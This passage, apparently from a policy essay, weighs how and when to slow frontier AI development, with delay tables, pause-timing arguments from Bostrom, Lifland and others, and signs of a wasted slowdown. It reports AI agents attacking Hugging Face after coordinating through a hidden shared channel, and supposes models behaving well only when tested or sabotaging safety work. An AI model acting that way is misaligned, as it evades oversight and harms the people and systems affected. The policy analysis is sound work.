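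The effect on competition depends on the rule. Testing and evaluators cost a similar amount for companies of any size. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. A rule that applies only at the frontier exempts most small companies, but it still burdens newcomers just as they begin to compete with the leaders.

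A growth cap, which limits how fast models may improve, would help the leading companies more than a capability gate, which bars companies from going above a certain score on a capability index without proof of safety. If every company may gain up to 15 points a year on the index, the leader stays ahead, whereas a gate lets the others catch up while the leader waits. Capability gates are therefore less self-serving than a growth cap, and a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself is the least self-serving. Regulators could further reduce the leaders' advantage by paying for the evaluators and by applying a growth cap only to the companies closest to the frontier.

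## Whether the slowdown would come early enough, and what the time would buy

Even a slowdown that every competitor accepted would fail if it began too late. After AI starts speeding up research, someone has to measure the change, and the people in charge have to believe the measurement and agree on what to do. Meanwhile, research continues at the faster pace.

### The chain of delays

Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long each step takes. Measurement can be slow even when the evidence is on a company's own computers. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and the company noticed only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic to estimate the company's pace, and its review of Anthropic's July models took almost four months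 to come out.

Seventeen days after revealing the attack, OpenAI accepted that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Anthropic took longer, eleven weeks, to get from Amodei's call for a slowdown to a 14-day waiting period, which has no effect until the company finishes training its next frontier model.

The table shows assumed delays, in months, based on these episodes. The last column is the most speculative, because Congress has never passed a law of this kind.

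| Step | One company acts alone | Companies reach an agreement | Congress passes a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the acceleration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Believe the measurement | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Decide what to do | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Put the brake into effect | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 18 |

The four-month response used in earlier examples is therefore about right for one company and optimistic for anything that needs rivals or Congress.

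How much time people have depends on when they start slowing development. Suppose it takes 24 months of ordinary progress to go from the start of the acceleration to the point where nobody can contain the most capable systems, and the first clearly dangerous ability appears halfway through.

| Speed-up factor | Time left if people start when research accelerates | Time left if they wait for a dangerous ability |
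|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 2 months |

A company acting alone that started early would be in time if AI sped up research by a factor of up to 6. If it waited for a dangerous ability to appear, the limit would be 3. For an agreement between companies, the limits are 3 and 1.5. A new law would come too late at any factor above about 1.3 even if lawmakers started early, and if they waited, it would come too late even if AI did not speed up research at all. This is the best argument for using automated AI research as the trigger, since it lets people start before anyone has seen a dangerous model.

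Amodei's own forecast leaves less time. In mid-September, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. An eight-month process that began then would finish in mid-May 2027, two months after the early end of his range, and an 18-month process would finish in March 2028. The Indian Express quotes him conceding that "passing laws can take time", which is why he wants companies to set voluntary standards at the same time.

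Legislators can do much of their part in advance. If Congress had already given an agency a threshold and the power to act on it, the decision might take one month instead of nine, and the slowdown might take effect in one month instead of three. The total would fall from 18 months to eight. Monthly reports from the companies could also shorten the time needed for measurement.

But people who react faster also act on weaker evidence. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, had a wide uncertainty interval. A government that acted on the first such estimate would sometimes slow down an industry whose progress had been unusually fast for only a few months.

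### What it costs to slow down too early

Safety researchers need capable AI systems to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people who worried about advanced AI had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and mostly produced theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. A pause in 2019 would probably have led to more of the same. Amodei makes this objection to the 2023 pause letter. The objection applies less to laws, treaties and inspection methods, which governments can work on without a highly capable model to study.

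If companies pause early for six months and nothing alarming turns up, their investors and governments will be harder to persuade to accept another pause. The lead over China is also limited, and a company that gives up three months of it in 2026 may not have those months available for a pause in 2027.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time for alignment but leaves people exposed for longer to other threats that better AI might reduce, such as engineered diseases. Delay lowers the total risk only if AI accounts for a large enough share of it.

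McAleese also lists a hardware overhang among the things that could make AI more dangerous. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example of a training cap. Suppose also that governments ban new frontier training for two years but don't restrict chip factories or research on algorithms. When the ban ends, a developer could go straight to training a model with 81 times the effective compute of the last one before the ban.

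That model would be as capable as the one developers would have had by then without a ban, but no more capable, because the overhang only cancels the delay. The added danger comes from reaching that level in a larger step. Without the ban, people would have had a year with a ninefold model, whose failures might have warned them about the next.

A real overhang would probably be smaller. Researchers who cannot train large models find better methods more slowly, and companies buy fewer chips if they expect a long ban. Governments could also end the ban in stages, allowing a ninefold increase first and the next increase only after six months of testing.

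People can usually recover from slowing down too early, but they may not be able to recover from slowing down too late. This favours erring on the early side, as long as the early slowdown leaves some lead and goodwill for later.

### Slowing down now or stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development when the acceleration begins, while people can still control the models, and hopes to gain an extra year or two.

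Lifland thinks that is far too little. He thinks researchers need many years, rather than one or two, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown has to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

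Häggström makes a more basic objection, comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, then revised this to 85 after the November essay. He says the driver needs to stop the car, so he sides with those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position its supporters and critics call SURA.

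A company can stop unilaterally with few delays because it doesn't have to convince anyone else. But its rivals may carry on, as they did when OpenAI paused some of its work.

The comparison also leaves out Amodei's main claim, that going slower would let people see further. Driving at 50 km/h is much safer than driving at 90 if research on today's models can show where the edge is, but otherwise slowing down only postpones the fall. The disagreement between them is largely about how quickly safety researchers can learn.

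Those who want a halt lasting decades, which MIRI's draft agreement would allow, have to explain how people would use the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. McAleese also lists improvements to human intelligence among the things that could lower the risk. The idea is speculative, but it would give a very long halt a purpose that a two-year slowdown couldn't serve.

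### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for nearly the opposite timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks what would be best for people alive today. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching it has a probability x of killing everyone. An immediate launch still raises life expectancy if:

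(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Launching at once may be better than never launching but worse than waiting a while. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly one in 40 dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the average person has an 80% chance of living to benefit from a launch now, and a year's delay lowers that chance by about two percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than that, say from 20% to 17%. Bostrom's full model also allows for how people value later years and a better quality of life.

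He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he leaves loosely defined), because researchers can then examine the real system and use its abilities. He assumes that progress will be very rapid for weeks to months, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and then very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. In some, it even helps to speed up before reaching AGI.

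Bostrom also shows why the length of the pause should depend on evidence. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 80% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, while a system with a 20% risk would do so about half the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

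The conclusion follows fairly naturally from the assumptions, but they leave out a great deal. Bostrom counts only people alive now. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best for someone who also cares about all future generations, if the delays lower the risk of extinction. An online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that any overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

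The model treats launch as a single event, which is the bigger problem for a slowdown of automated AI research. A company would probably use AGI internally before deploying it, so a misaligned system could already be sabotaging safety work during the pause. Research would also be moving fastest when somebody had to stop it. At a speed-up factor of 10, the 24 months of ordinary progress in the earlier example would take 2.4 months, less than the four months one company needs to react. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A late pause is credible only if somebody has prepared the means of stopping and tested it long before.

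### Preparing without slowing yet

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to build the means to slow AI development but not to use it yet. In a two-part article setting out the think tank's case, Tim Fist and Saif Khan argue that full automation of AI research is plausible and could be dangerous, but that nobody knows how much it would speed up progress. Company leaders speak of full automation in 2028, while in a simple METR forecast AI automates more than 99% of research tasks by 2032.

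IFP proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would lead it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The rule would aim to prevent leaps like the one Mythos made in cybersecurity from happening every week or day.

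In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 measures that should be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. One is an annual budget of at least $84 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The think tank also fears that a government caught unprepared would panic and do something crude, such as banning new data centres.

A threshold agreed in advance would also let people who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate support the same policy, since those who expect no acceleration would expect the rule never to apply. But IFP has not said where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part. It also relied on an Epoch AI finding from August that progress had not recently sped up, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If a sensible threshold is close to the current pace, there is no longer much difference between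 preparing and slowing down.

A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that their plan to extend the American lead sounds like more of the race they want to manage. The objection is partly right. Export controls and better security extend the lead by slowing other countries, but IFP also wants more electricity and data centres in the United States, which could speed up American research unless a rule restricted how companies used them.

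### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei wants to use the time for operations, testing, interpretability and alignment. Amodei also mentions public debate about how people should use the technology.

Operational work produces results fastest. OpenAI introduced its stricter security rules and new monitoring system within about four weeks of revealing the Hugging Face attack. These fixes clearly reduce some risks, though outside evaluators have not yet verified all of them.

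Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice, apart from the economic and social ones. But he doubts that careful management and moderate caution will keep the risk acceptable as companies approach superintelligence.

Extra weeks of testing let evaluators find more faults, repeat tests after a repair, and spend longer studying how agents work together. Testing reduces risk only if someone then fixes the model or withholds it. Interpretability could make the tests more trustworthy, for example by showing whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Nobody knows whether a reliable method for this is six months or ten years away.

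How much a slowdown of a year or two would help depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that rate. Suppose the risk is 20%. If safety research halves it every year, a two-year slowdown brings it down to 5%. If halving it takes five years, the same slowdown brings it down to only about 15%. Bostrom's model covers a wide range of rates, but he assumed them. The repairs at OpenAI show that developers can fix known faults in a few weeks, but this is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found yet.

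### Whether AI can speed up safety research

AI itself could make the time more productive. IFP reports that in an Anthropic experiment on a safety problem, AI agents improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. Each side had five to seven days.

The result is striking, but it did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment shows that agents can search quickly for a better method once people have decided what counts as better, but much of alignment consists of making that decision.

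If AI tripled the pace of safety research, researchers could do three years' worth of work during a one-year slowdown. Under Amdahl's law, the pace could at most triple if checking results still took people a third of the time that the research originally required. Companies could hire more reviewers, though training them would take time.

It is also hard to speed up safety research while holding capabilities back, because much of the work advances both. Critics of a pause argue that alignment research cannot flourish without new capabilities to study. That seems too strong for a slowdown now, because researchers still have much to learn from existing models, but it becomes more persuasive the longer a halt lasts.

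Better models are more productive research assistants, but their work is harder to check, and a misaligned one could give researchers bad advice about aligning its successor without their noticing. This favours Amodei's timing over Bostrom's, because researchers can still follow the work of the weaker models available when automation begins, whereas a pause after AGI would make them rely on a system they have not yet learned to trust.

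### Signs of a wasted slowdown

A slowdown can pass without making anyone safer. In September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A slowdown of that kind would mostly hide progress. Embedded evaluators and governments could watch for these signs that the time is going to waste:

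1. Unreleased models keep improving at the old pace while public releases slow down.
2. Chips and staff officially move to safety, but after a few months capability research is using as much compute as before.
3. Agents keep causing the same kinds of incident, and companies take just as long to notice.
4. Models fail tests and the company's plans never change.
5. Safety methods work on small models and keep failing on the most capable ones.
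6. Developers stockpile chips and methods for one enormous training run on the day the limit ends.
7. Six months pass and governments still have no agreed threshold, no legal power to act on one, and no inspection method that they have tried in a real data centre.
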